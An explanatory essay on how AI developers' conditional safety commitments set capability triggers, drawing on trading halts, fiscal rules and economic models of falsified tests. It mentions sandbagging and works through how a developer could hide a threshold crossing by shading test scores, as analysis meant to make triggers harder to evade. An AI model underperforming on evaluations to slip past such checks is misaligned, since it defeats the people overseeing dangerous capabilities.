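# Designing threshold triggers for conditional AI safety commitments

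## What a conditional safety commitment is and what its trigger consists of

A conditional AI safety commitment, usually called an *if-then commitment* for short, is an AI developer's promise to take a stated action if one of its models reaches a stated capability. The action might be adding safeguards, delaying a release or halting further training. In the standard example, the developer promises that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it will neither release the model nor keep it where thieves could copy it until stronger protections are in place.

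People who disagree about how near the danger is can still agree on such a promise. Someone who expects the capability next year gets protections next year if they are right, and someone who thinks it will never arrive gives up little beyond the cost of running tests. The *trigger* is the rule for deciding whether the promise's condition has been met. It specifies what to measure, who measures it, and what level makes the promised action due. If the developer can change or reinterpret the trigger to suit itself, the promise doesn't constrain it. If outsiders suspect that it can, they have little reason to believe the promise, even when the developer is honest.

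### The parts of a trigger

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, set out the weapons promise in unusual detail in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which it followed from May 2025 until it rewrote the document in February 2026. The *trigger variable*, the quantity that determines whether the company must act, is how much a model helps people with a basic technical education who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The *threshold*, the level at which the company must act, is reached when the model can "significantly help" such people. An appendix defines the baseline as what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year but no specialist knowledge. The appendix gives no numerical threshold. In a footnote, Anthropic admitted that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and kept a confidential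 list of worrying capabilities instead.

A threshold can be stated in numbers. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on conditional commitments from early on, gave an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. His threshold might lie where a malicious person with a college education but no relevant expertise, given perhaps $50,000 and six months, would have a better than 10 percent chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Nobody can measure that chance directly, because doing so would require volunteers to make and release the weapon.

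Developers therefore rely on *capability evaluations*, tests of what a model can do. At the resource-intensive end of Karnofsky's range, novices with and without the model attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hard parts of the real work. At the other end, the model answers biology questions. A model that fails one of these simpler tests is probably far from the threshold, but a model that passes may or may not be near it. In a sequel, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. He wrote that a developer whose model did well on those should arguably assume a strong possibility of the dangerous capability, since no practical test remained that could rule it out.

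Scores also depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. They can be lowered by *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance by the model or by the developer running the test. Even without sandbagging, a score is only a proxy for a capability, and Pistillo (2025) notes in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that the capability is itself a proxy for risk.

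A *safety buffer*, the margin between the level at which the trigger fires and the level the developer believes to be dangerous, compensates for some of this imprecision. Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, set a numerical buffer. The company measured progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with gains from better algorithms. It aimed for a sixfold margin and planned to test at every fourfold increase. If the dangerous level is D, a test at D/6 or above fires the trigger. In the worst case, a model falls just short of D/6 at one test and grows fourfold before the next. The trigger then fires at about 4D/6, which is a third of D below the dangerous level.

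The arithmetic is correct, but using it requires knowing D. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin, saying that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how wide the buffer should be. Under the rule that replaced it, the company must act as though a model has crossed the threshold unless it can show that the model is sufficiently far below it. This rule also creates a buffer, whose width depends on how much evidence the people judging the model require.

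Anthropic's own staff run the tests and write a report, and the chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final determination. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults, receive the report before a release, but the policy gives them no vote. OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Its chief executive or a delegate makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risks that remain, according to a clause that appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

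The *response* is what the developer must do once the trigger fires. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic promised protections that would withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security that would keep criminals, terrorists and most other attackers from stealing the model, though not a state that targeted the company specifically. If these are not ready, the company may use stopgaps that give the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If it cannot do that either, it must withdraw the model from use or delete it, and must not train a comparable model until the security is in place. This is a *step response*, because all of it is required at a single threshold. A *graded response* grows with the trigger variable, so a small change in a score makes only a small difference to what the developer has to do.

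The response ends when the safeguards meet the promised standard, whether or not the outside danger has changed. The two officials who decide whether the trigger has fired also decide when the safeguards meet that standard.

An *escape clause* is a written condition under which the developer may suspend the promised action. Under Anthropic's clause, which is in a footnote, the company might lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic did this, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic itself judges whether the condition holds.

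Someone must also have the power to amend the rule. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists four revisions between April and July 2026, three of which changed a capability threshold. The company gave reasons, and conceded that its threshold for automated AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize". Such repairs may well be necessary, but it is hard for outsiders to tell them from changes that weaken the commitment.

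### Origin and spread

METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed the general scheme in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic published the first such policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic wrote that perhaps the policy's most notable feature was a commitment to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic removed that commitment in 2026.

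METR wanted each policy to name the capabilities that would be too dangerous to handle, the protections then in place, the tests that would give early warning, the response if protections lagged, and how outsiders could check. It foresaw that tests might "constantly sound false alarms" and that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. For the second problem, METR suggested an escape clause with stricter conditions than the one Anthropic later wrote. A developer would have to exhaust the alternatives first and then tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. METR did not expect voluntary promises to contain the danger and saw them partly as practice for regulation. Looking back in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky listed creating "forcing functions" as the first goal, because a company that has made its next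 model conditional on a safeguard has a reason to build the safeguard in time.

Governments took up the idea quickly. On 21 May 2024 the UK government announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. The companies promised to define thresholds of intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. Karnofsky's paper, published that September, treated the company policies as instances of one general framework that regulators could also adopt.

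By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frontier AI safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Nine of the twelve defined capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Six of the Seoul signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no such policy, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These commitments are no longer purely voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, though they can choose the thresholds.

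Reviewers have rated the policies' contents poorly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, so some of the shortfall reflects how new the field is. Reviewers have also complained more specifically that the policies lack numbers and auditors, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) repeated both complaints.

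### Older triggers in markets and budgets

Stock exchanges adopted automatic trading halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current American rule, all share trading stops for fifteen minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. It stops for another fifteen minutes at 13 percent, and for the rest of the day at 20 percent. The two shorter halts do not apply late in the afternoon. Everyone can see the trigger variable, the threshold is a number, and the rule sets in advance how long each halt lasts.

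Governments bind themselves in a similar way with automatic fiscal rules. Some rules release money, such as the one in the United States that makes extra weeks of unemployment benefits available when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level. Others restrain spending. The European Union limits its members' annual deficits to 3 percent of national output, and a government that exceeds the limit can face a formal procedure and demands to reduce its deficit. Each government compiles and reports its own deficit, and the Union's statistical office checks the figures.

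Economists have studied two ways people's behaviour distorts such triggers. The *magnet effect* occurs when a trigger variable speeds up towards a threshold because people act before the response arrives. Suppose a petrol station announces that it will ration fuel once its tank is a quarter full. Drivers who would have waited until the weekend fill up today, so the tank reaches a quarter sooner. *Bunching* is an excess of reported values just on the favourable side of a threshold. If teachers mark their own pupils' exams and the pass mark is 50, we should expect unusually many 50s and unusually few 49s.

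A trigger can also be wrong. A *false alarm* occurs when it fires and there is no danger, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke detector. A *missed alarm* occurs when it fails to fire despite the danger. Lowering the threshold or widening the safety buffer reduces missed alarms but increases false ones. The benefit is smaller than it looks because, like a household that takes the battery out of its smoke detector, people may disable a trigger after too many false alarms.

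### Three questions to ask of any trigger

Triggers differ in how easily one party can change the measured value. Hardly anyone can move a large market alone. A trader who fears a halt can only try to sell before the others do, and a magnet effect, if there is one, comes from many traders doing the same. A government can change its deficit directly by cutting spending or, more easily, by postponing a payment until January. A developer that tests its own model has at least as much control, because it picks the tests, decides how much elicitation to do, and chooses which version of the model to examine and when.

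A trigger's reliability depends partly on who measures it and whether others can check the result. A stock index is calculated from public prices, so an error would be noticed almost at once. A government reports its own deficit, but common accounting definitions apply and outside statisticians check the figure. Model tests have weaker shared definitions and less outside checking. British officials, whom Pistillo cites, asked for thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. "Significantly help" does not meet that standard, and outsiders seldom have the same evidence as the company. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, welcomed the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced in 2026 but noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they still rest largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's current policy provides for external reviewers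 in some cases, but their task is to criticise its report, and the policy does not require them to repeat the company's tests.

Triggers differ in who bears the burden when they fire. A trading halt affects the whole market at once, and some traders welcome the pause. A government that exceeds its deficit limit takes the political blame for the cuts. Under a conditional safety commitment, the developer measures whether the threshold has been crossed, and it also has the most to lose from declaring that it has. It pays for the safeguards and may lose months of revenue and fall behind its rivals, while the public gets most of the benefit of its caution.

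On each count, a lone developer looks more like a government reporting its own deficit than a trader in a large market. The obvious worries are bunching and alarms missed through weak elicitation or a generous reading of an ambiguous result, rather than a rush towards the threshold, because the developer has no crowd of other traders to act ahead of. The comparison is imperfect. Economists can look for bunching in decades of deficit figures from dozens of countries, but a dozen developers testing a few models a year produce too few results to detect it that way. Developers also compete, and a company that expects its next model to cross a threshold might rush out a release before the required response is due, which would be a magnet effect produced by a single firm.

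## What economic theory predicts about triggers

A company that rushes out a release before a threshold takes effect behaves much like a trader who sells ahead of a trading halt. Economists have modelled such traders in detail. They have also modelled people who falsify the tests others judge them by, and governments that make promises they will later want to break. These models can show which incentives a rule creates and under what conditions, but not how strong those incentives are for a developer that tests itself, because that depends on quantities nobody has measured, such as how hard it is to fake a low score.

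### Selling before the halt

The standard account of the rush is a model that the finance professor Avanidhar Subrahmanyam published in 1994. In the model, traders have to sell, perhaps to raise cash, but can choose when. Normally they would wait until there were many buyers, because a sale then moves the price less. The possibility of a halt makes waiting risky, because traders who wait cannot sell if the price reaches the threshold first. This risk grows as the price nears the threshold, until it outweighs the benefit of a better price later. Traders then sell early, while there are fewer buyers, so each sale pushes the price down further towards the threshold.

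A hypothetical example shows how this can cause the halt that everyone fears, even if nobody panics. Suppose the index is down 4 percent and trading stops if it falls 7 percent. Eight funds each have one block of shares to sell, and each sale lowers the index by half a point until fresh buyers arrive. If four funds sell in the morning and four in the afternoon, the index is down at most 6 percent in the morning and trading continues. But bad news at lunchtime might stop trading before the afternoon, so under this rule it is sensible for each fund to sell in the morning. When all eight try to do so, the sixth sale brings the fall to 7 percent and trading stops, with two funds still holding their shares.

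In *Stock market circuit breakers*, a 2012 review for the British government, Subrahmanyam adds that halting trading in only one market moves traders and price swings to substitute markets. The AI equivalent would be a trigger that applied only to public release, which would leave a developer free to use the same model internally.

Borrowing gives investors another reason to sell early. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) models a market with two groups of investors who disagree about how fast company profits will grow. In its main example, the optimists hold 90 percent of the wealth and borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. Without a trading halt, the share price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by wealth (strictly a harmonic average, which makes little difference here). If the optimists think a share is worth 100 and the pessimists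 98, the price is about 99.8.

A halt lets the pessimists set the price, even though they own just a tenth of the wealth. Borrowers cannot sell while the market is closed and could lose everything if the news gets worse, so the optimists must repay their debts before it closes. They can then keep only the shares that their own wealth will buy. The pessimists must hold the rest, and they will do so only at their own valuation, so the price at the halt is 98. Optimists who see the threshold approaching start selling before they have to. Each piece of bad news then lowers the price both because companies are worth less and because the halt is nearer.

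A threshold 5 percent below the opening price greatly increases volatility, the size of the price swings. Without the threshold, volatility peaks at about 3.2 percent a day. With it, volatility at the threshold reaches 6 percent if the market gets there a quarter of the way through the day, but only 4.5 percent if it gets there three-quarters of the way through, because a halt would then leave investors stuck for less time. The effect is strongest when pessimists are few. If they held half the wealth, the price would already be about 99 before any halt, so it would have less far to fall.

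The same calculations produce a magnet effect, meaning that a market at a given price near the threshold is more likely to reach it within the next ten or thirty minutes than it would be if no halt existed. Chen and colleagues warn that a regulator who sets a threshold using records from a period without halts will underestimate how often it will trigger, and may set it too tight. Someone who sets a capability threshold from tests run when nothing depended on the results could make a similar mistake, though probably in the opposite direction, because developers will have a reason to keep their scores low once the threshold applies.

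These results depend heavily on the optimists' borrowing. If the optimists are rich enough to own the whole market without debt, a halt can raise prices and reduce volatility. Even in the main version of the model, halts make daily price ranges above 6 percent less likely, though they make ranges between 4.5 and 6 percent more likely.

A halt that creates a magnet effect may still do good overall. The published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) found that a halt can make investors as a whole better or worse off, depending on why they trade. A halt does damage when investors are trading to share risks, with cautious people selling shares to those more willing to hold them. But it can protect investors who are trading on mistaken beliefs, since they lose money on average. The value of a developer's pause likewise depends on what the developer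 would otherwise have done in that time.

The researchers also tested the model on 2013 to 2020 transactions in futures contracts that closely track the S&P 500, according to Vereckey's account for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market approached the nearest threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and large downward moves became more likely. Volatility also rose faster close to the threshold. Falling markets tend to be turbulent with or without a halt, so the general pattern is weak evidence for the model. The acceleration is harder to explain that way, but a bad enough day might produce it too, and studies of other markets disagree about whether the rush occurs.

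Other theoretical work supports trading halts. Kodres's 2020 brief, *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, observes that models in which some traders know more than others tend to favour them. In one such argument, well-informed buyers avoid a chaotic market because they cannot tell what price they will pay, and a pause brings them back by letting orders collect. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, modelled investors who may all need cash at the same time, either now or later. Some sell now to get ahead of the others, and those sales are wasteful if the later emergency never comes. A halt can prevent them, but a regulator cannot tell these sellers from those who need the money today.

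The best threshold in that model therefore depends on which emergency is more likely. If investors probably need cash now, the threshold should be loose enough to let them sell. If a later emergency is fairly likely, a tight threshold helps to contain the large amount of wasteful early selling. But if a later emergency is possible but unlikely, a very tight threshold makes matters worse, because it limits how far the price can fall against an early seller and so makes selling early cheap insurance. Hui Chen gives similar advice based on the opposing model, and told Vereckey that a threshold set too close to a market's normal swings "could backfire". Because the two models differ on whether halts cause or cure early selling, their agreement that tight thresholds can backfire is some evidence that this is true.

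### Triggers that are harder to predict

Traders can rush ahead of a halt only because they know where the threshold is. *On rules versus discretion in procedures to halt trade* (Subrahmanyam, 1995) compares automatic halts with halts that officials call when they judge them necessary. Officials can look at more than the price, so they might leave the market open when a fall reflects real news and close it when buyers have disappeared. Because traders cannot be sure when officials will act, they also have less reason to sell at any particular price. Subrahmanyam later proposed discretionary halts as a way to weaken the magnet effect, but said officials should use them rarely.

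Investors may distrust discretionary halts because they fear that officials will close the market arbitrarily, and Subrahmanyam conceded that a fixed rule might do more to reassure small investors. Kim, Yagüe and Yang (2003), in *Trading Halts or Price Limits*, trace the case for fixed limits to an informal 1981 argument by Lester Telser, who preferred them because traders can predict them. The objection to discretion is stronger for a conditional safety commitment because, unlike market officials, a developer would bear the losses from a halt it called.

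A trigger can include a random element without giving anyone discretion over it. Subrahmanyam (1997), in *The ex ante effects of trade halting rules on informed trading strategies*, studied investors who have information that other traders lack. Such an investor would like to place one large order before the news gets out, but places smaller ones because a large order might itself set off the halt. Dealers then face more risk that a small order comes from someone who knows more than they do, so they charge more to fill it. Ordinary small investors, whom the halt was meant to protect, end up paying more. Subrahmanyam showed that adding a random element to the halting rule reduces this problem, because the informed investor can no longer work out exactly how large an order is safe.

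That investor resembles an AI developer more closely than the eight funds do, because it is a single well-informed party that keeps its visible actions just below the level that would fire the trigger. If a developer drew the random threshold or picked the date of a surprise test itself, it would know the result and have no reason to behave differently, so someone outside would have to do it.

### Hiding a crossing

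A developer that controls its own test can avoid reaching a threshold by reporting a lower score. Suppose that taking m points off its score costs the developer m²/2, in units of money. This covers the work of arranging weak elicitation, the risk of exposure, and the harm of knowing less about its own product. The cost rises with the square of m because large reductions are much harder to excuse than small ones. Suppose also that reporting a score at or above the threshold costs the developer 50, for safeguards and delay.

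Under a step response, a developer whose true score is 6 points over the threshold can spend 18 to hide the excess and save 50. Hiding 9 points costs 40.5, which is still worthwhile. Hiding 10 points costs exactly 50, and beyond that the developer does better to report honestly. So every developer up to 10 points over the threshold reports a score just below it. An outsider would see scores bunched just below the threshold and none in the 10 points above it, and could not tell a model that was 1 point over from one that was 9 points over.

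If the same cost of 50 is instead spread evenly over the 50 points above the threshold, each reported point adds 1, so taking a point off the score saves only 1. Removing the first point costs 0.5, but removing a second would bring the total to 2, an extra 1.5 for a saving of 1. The developer therefore stops at 1 point. In general, it shades until the marginal cost of hiding more, m, equals the saving of 1 per point. Developers throughout the range do the same, and anyone who knows their costs can add the point back to get the true score.

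A secret threshold has the same effect as a gradual response. If an outside body draws the threshold at random from those 50 points after the developer has reported, each reported point raises the chance of the full response by one in fifty. That costs the developer 1 on average, so it again understates its score by 1 point. Both designs remove the single place where a small change in the reported score saves a large amount of money.

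The graded response encourages honesty but gives weak protection just above the threshold. This does little harm if danger grows slowly with the score, but it matters a great deal if danger arrives suddenly, as it might when a model becomes able to help with the one step of a weapons project that had defeated novices. The table shows how much of the full set of safeguards the developer adopts, on the assumption that a model is harmless below a certain score and fully dangerous at or above it.

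| True score relative to the dangerous level | Step response at the dangerous level | Graded response over the next 50 points | Step response 10 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 below | none | none | none |
| 5 above | none | 8% | all |
| 11 above | all | 20% | all |
| 30 above | all | 58% | all |
| 60 above | all | all | all |

At 5 points above the dangerous level, the step response gives no protection because the developer hides the crossing, while the graded response gives very little. From 10 to 50 points above, the graded response is much worse than the step response. The gradual increase could start 50 points earlier so that it was complete at the dangerous level, but then models that posed no danger would need expensive safeguards.

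The last column is a step response with a safety buffer, and in this example it protects best. A developer whose model has reached the dangerous level is at least 10 points over the trigger, so it gains nothing by hiding. The developers who still hide have models below the dangerous level, so their dishonesty does no direct harm. But the buffer must match the incentive to cheat. If the response costs C, a developer can gain by hiding up to √(2C) points. A response that costs 200 instead of 50 needs a buffer of 20 points instead of 10, and a developer that finds cheating easier than outsiders assume will get past either buffer. Anthropic's abandoned sixfold margin allowed for growth between tests, and allowing for cheating would have taken a separate calculation.

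Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta reached a similar design in *Test Design Under Falsification* (2022), a general treatment of tests that candidates can secretly falsify at a cost. The best test in their model sets a higher standard than the examiner needs. Candidates who meet the true standard then falsify a little to reach the higher one, and the examiner tolerates this. The test also passes some unqualified candidates at random, because a candidate with some chance of passing honestly has less reason to cheat. Random passes may be acceptable in a school exam, but a regulator would find them hard to defend for an AI model that might help someone build a weapon.

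The example favors the graded response by assuming that cheating costs every developer the same. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2022) examines what happens when people differ. Suppose one developer refuses to shade its score at all, while for another each reduction costs only a quarter as much as before. Under the graded response, the second developer takes off 4 points, so a reported score of 30 could mean a true score of 30 or 34. If the response were twice as steep, the second developer would take off 8 points and the same report could mean 30 or 38, so the score reveals less when more depends on it.

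Frankel and Kartik conclude that whoever sets the rule should commit to responding less strongly to the data than seems warranted. This commitment is hard to keep. The weaker response discourages manipulation, so the scores that come in are fairly reliable, and the rule-maker will be tempted to act on them in full. If developers expect that, they will manipulate their scores from the start.

### Keeping the promise

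Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described that temptation in *Rules Rather Than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, the government announces that it will not build dams to protect houses on a flood plain where nobody ought to build. If people believed this, they would stay away and nobody would need a dam. But people can see that once the houses are standing, the government will prefer building a dam to letting the houses flood, so they build. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, meaning that the best plan to announce is not the best plan to carry out later, even if the government's goals and information stay the same.

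A developer's promise to pause has the same structure. The promise brings early benefits, such as the confidence of staff, customers and officials. By the time the trigger fires, the developer has already had those benefits, and pausing mostly hurts it. A listener who thinks this through will trust the promise less, however sincerely the developer means it. A penalty for breaking the promise, such as legal sanctions, resignations or lost trust, can make it believable.

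Suppose that a developer would lose 60 by breaking its promise and would usually lose 20 by keeping it. In rare cases, perhaps when a reckless rival is about to take the whole market, it would lose 100 by keeping it. Only the developer knows which case has arisen. If the promise is rigid, the developer keeps it in ordinary times, since 20 is less than 60, and breaks it in the rare case, since 60 is less than 100.

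If the commitment includes an escape clause that costs 40 to invoke, the developer still keeps the promise in ordinary times, because doing so costs only 20. In the rare case it invokes the clause, because 40 is less than both the 60 it would cost to break the promise and the 100 it would cost to keep it. Outsiders don't need to know the developer's true costs, since the clause is worth invoking only when the need is real. If the rare case comes up one time in ten, the developer's average cost falls only slightly, from 24 to 22. The larger gain is that the rule survives. When the developer invokes the clause openly, observers know that it faced something exceptional and did what it had said it would do, whereas after a breach they would know only that the promise had failed.

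The clause works only if the penalty for invoking it is the right size. If the penalty is below 20, the ordinary burden of keeping the promise, the developer would invoke the clause every time and the promise would be empty. If it is above 60, the developer would break the promise instead. A developer that judges for itself whether the conditions hold, and loses nothing by saying that they do, faces a penalty close to zero. METR's proposed clause would have imposed a penalty through its duty to warn employees and state authorities, and Anthropic's milder duties impose a smaller one. The right penalty also changes over time. If competition raises the ordinary burden of keeping the promise from 20 to 45, the developer would routinely invoke a clause with a penalty of 40.

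Susanne Lohmann worked out a version of this for central banks in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). A government hands control of inflation to a banker who dislikes it more than the government does, but can still overrule the banker if it accepts a fixed penalty. In normal times overruling isn't worth the penalty, so the banker acts independently. In a severe crisis it would be, so the banker gives way just far enough to avoid being overruled. The power to overrule therefore changes the banker's decisions even though the government never uses it. Similarly, a safety official at an AI company who expects the chief executive to override a strict finding may deliver a lenient one, and outsiders would see no sign that anyone had invoked an exception.

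In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos considered a person who wants to save but expects to face both temptations and genuine needs, which nobody else can tell apart. If the person can claim a need without penalty, they will do so whenever they are tempted. The best rule therefore always includes a minimum level of saving that no claim can reduce. Under fairly broad conditions, that minimum is the whole rule, and the person is free to choose how much more to save. The counterpart for an AI developer would be a basic set of safeguards that applies whatever the developer says about its circumstances, with any stricter measures left to its judgement.

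An escape clause becomes worthwhile again when someone can check the agent's reason for using it. *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) adds an inspector to the model. If inspection takes few enough resources, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The agent acts freely up to the limit, but to exceed it must request an inspection and show a real need. This result differs from that of Amador and colleagues because it assumes different circumstances. A clause is worth having if the agent loses something by using it or if an outsider can verify the reason. Otherwise, a firm minimum does better.

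Sometimes the best available rule is one that its author expects to be broken. In *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (2022), Halac and Yared studied governments that can ignore a deficit limit and face only a limited penalty. Under certain conditions, the best rule is a single limit with the largest possible penalty for any breach. Setting this limit so tight that a government will break it in an extreme emergency can make sense, but only if the available penalties are weak and such emergencies are rare. In the example above, the designer could loosen the promise until the developer kept it even in the rare case, but that would weaken safeguards the rest of the time.

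### Why a harsher response can backfire

The theories of commitment assume everyone can see a breach. Savings, deficits and inflation all show up in figures others can inspect. But a developer can hide that it has crossed a threshold and appear to be keeping its promise. This gives it an option that the governments in Halac and Yared's model don't have, besides complying or breaking the promise openly.

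Combining the two examples shows how these options interact. Suppose open breach costs 60, as before, and hiding a crossing of m points costs m²/2. If the response costs 50, developers hide crossings of up to 10 points and comply above that. If a regulator then requires stronger safeguards, raising the cost of the response to 100, compliance costs more than open breach at every score. Developers now hide crossings of up to about 11 points, where hiding costs 60, and breach the rule openly above that, so the stricter requirement produces no safeguards at any score.

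The regulator might respond by raising the penalty for open breach to 150. Developers far above the threshold would comply again, since complying costs 100, less than the penalty. But those nearer to it would now hide crossings of up to 14 points, the size at which hiding costs as much as complying. Compared with the original rule, the safeguards are stronger where they apply, but more dangerous models escape them.

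Making crossings harder to hide reduces the second problem. If outside testers made every reduction in the score four times as costly, developers would hide only crossings of up to 7 points and comply with the rest. This works only while the penalty for openly breaking the promise exceeds the cost of the response. With the penalty back at 60, the same testers would catch more crossings, but the developers they caught would openly break the promise instead of complying.

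## Do traders rush towards a trading halt? Field and laboratory studies

In theory, traders have a reason to sell before a halt, but after some three decades of research economists still disagree about whether they do. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 studies of real markets, of which 21 found a magnet effect and 12 did not.

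This evidence can show whether people hurry when they see a compulsory stop coming, as an AI developer might by releasing a model early. But traders do not report the prices that trigger a halt, so the evidence cannot show whether a developer would report its own test scores honestly.

### The main kinds of halt

American exchanges now halt the whole market at falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent, having rewritten the rule several times. The original rule, of 1988, stopped trading for an hour after the Dow Jones index fell 250 points and for two hours after it fell 400. As the index rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage fall. The original 250 points had been roughly 12 percent of the index, but by October 1997 the first threshold was only about 4.5 percent, even though the exchanges had raised it to 350 points. In 1998 they switched to percentages, at first 10, 20 and 30. They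 later lowered the percentages and replaced the Dow with the S&P 500, which is a better basis for halting shares and futures together, according to *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020) by IEX, a smaller American exchange.

Individual American stocks have price bands. Most stocks priced above $3 cannot trade more than 5 or 10 percent, depending on the stock, away from their average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of its band, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

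Many Asian exchanges use daily price limits instead. When Sifat and Mohamad compiled their list in 2019, a share in Shanghai or Taiwan could move at most 10 percent from the previous day's close, while Malaysia and Thailand allowed 30 percent. Trading can continue at the limit price but not beyond it. If nobody will buy at the lowest permitted price, shareholders cannot sell until the price recovers or the next trading day begins.

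European exchanges favour short volatility interruptions. The exchange stops continuous trading in a share if the next trade would fall outside a set range around a reference price, and usually collects orders for an auction during the interruption. In Paris one such range was 2 percent and the interruption lasted four minutes, while in London the figures were 5 percent and five minutes.

### Telling a rush from a falling market

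Falling markets are turbulent and often keep falling, with or without a halt, so heavy selling just before a halt is weak evidence that the halt caused it.

The choice of cases can also make it look as if traders rushed. Suppose a share price moves one point up or down each minute on the toss of a fair coin, starting well above its lower limit. If a researcher collects only the episodes that ended at the limit, the last two moves in each will be downward. The price must have been one point above the limit before the final move, and two points above it before that, since otherwise it would have hit the limit earlier. The price therefore seems to speed up at the end, even though nobody hurried.

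Researchers therefore need to know how the same market would have behaved without a halt nearby. Some have compared different hours of the same day, or periods before and after an exchange introduced its halt rule, and used statistical models to subtract the usual momentum. Others have built small markets in a laboratory, where they can switch the halt on and off.

### New York in 1997 and the Asian price limits

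The American market-wide trading halt was first triggered on 27 October 1997. *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements* (Goldstein and Kavajecz, 2000) examines orders for 100 New York-listed stocks in three half-hour windows that afternoon. In the first, which began at 12:59, the market was falling but the index was well above the threshold. In the second, the index came within 6 points of the threshold without reaching it. The third ended at 2:36, when trading stopped. If the halt caused a rush, it should appear near the end of the second and third windows but not in the first.

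It is unclear whether sellers rushed to trade before the halt. Four of the six busiest three-minute intervals for orders to sell at once at any price fell in the last nine minutes of the two later windows. But the earliest window had a burst of similar size, and there was a lull from 2:18 to 2:30, just before the halt. The average sell order was also larger in one stretch of the earliest window than at the end of the others.

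Buyers gave a clearer sign. In the last nine minutes of both later windows, they cancelled unusually large amounts of their standing offers to buy at a stated price. Nothing similar happened in the earliest window. Some buyers may only have been lowering their offers, and Goldstein and Kavajecz concluded that the effects were difficult to distinguish from the extra activity that comes with any large fall. Their study also covered only one day. The SEC's *Trading Analysis*, the American market regulator's account of the episode, listed worry about an early closure among several things that may have made prices fall faster, and found no single cause.

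Daily price limits provide far more cases, since individual shares hit their limits much more often than whole markets do. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, followed the five-minute price changes of 345 Taiwanese shares from January 1998 to March 1999. Their model predicted each change from the previous three and allowed for recent volatility, so that ordinary momentum would not count as a magnet effect. Prices still accelerated markedly as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence for the same effect near the lower limit was weak. The researchers simulated trading strategies based on the pattern and judged it large enough to matter economically.

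Hsieh, Kim and Yang's *The magnet effect of price limits* (2009) used individual Taiwanese transactions to estimate how likely the next price change was to continue in the same direction. The chance of a further rise increased significantly near the upper limit, and that of a further fall increased near the lower one. In Korea, Du, Liu and Rhee's *An Anatomy of the Magnet Effect* (2005) found acceleration in price changes, trading volume, volatility, and the flow and type of orders. Investors placed more orders, including a larger share to trade at once. All five measures accelerated faster under a narrower limit than under a wider one, which fits the theoretical warning against tight thresholds.

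Fear of being unable to sell does not easily explain the strong pull upwards in Taiwan. Buyers may fear missing a rise, but few have to buy as urgently as an indebted investor has to sell. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2017), in *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior*, found another possible cause in account records from the Shenzhen exchange. Large investors tended to buy a share on the day it hit its 10 percent upper limit and sell it the next day. The more they bought, the more the price later fell back.

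VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect*, a summary by the same researchers, describes speculators who push a share up to its limit so that they can sell at a profit the next day. Presumably this works because the limit leaves some eager buyers without shares overnight. Any acceleration these speculators cause looks like a magnet effect but does not come from a fear of being locked in.

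### European interruptions and the halts of March 2020

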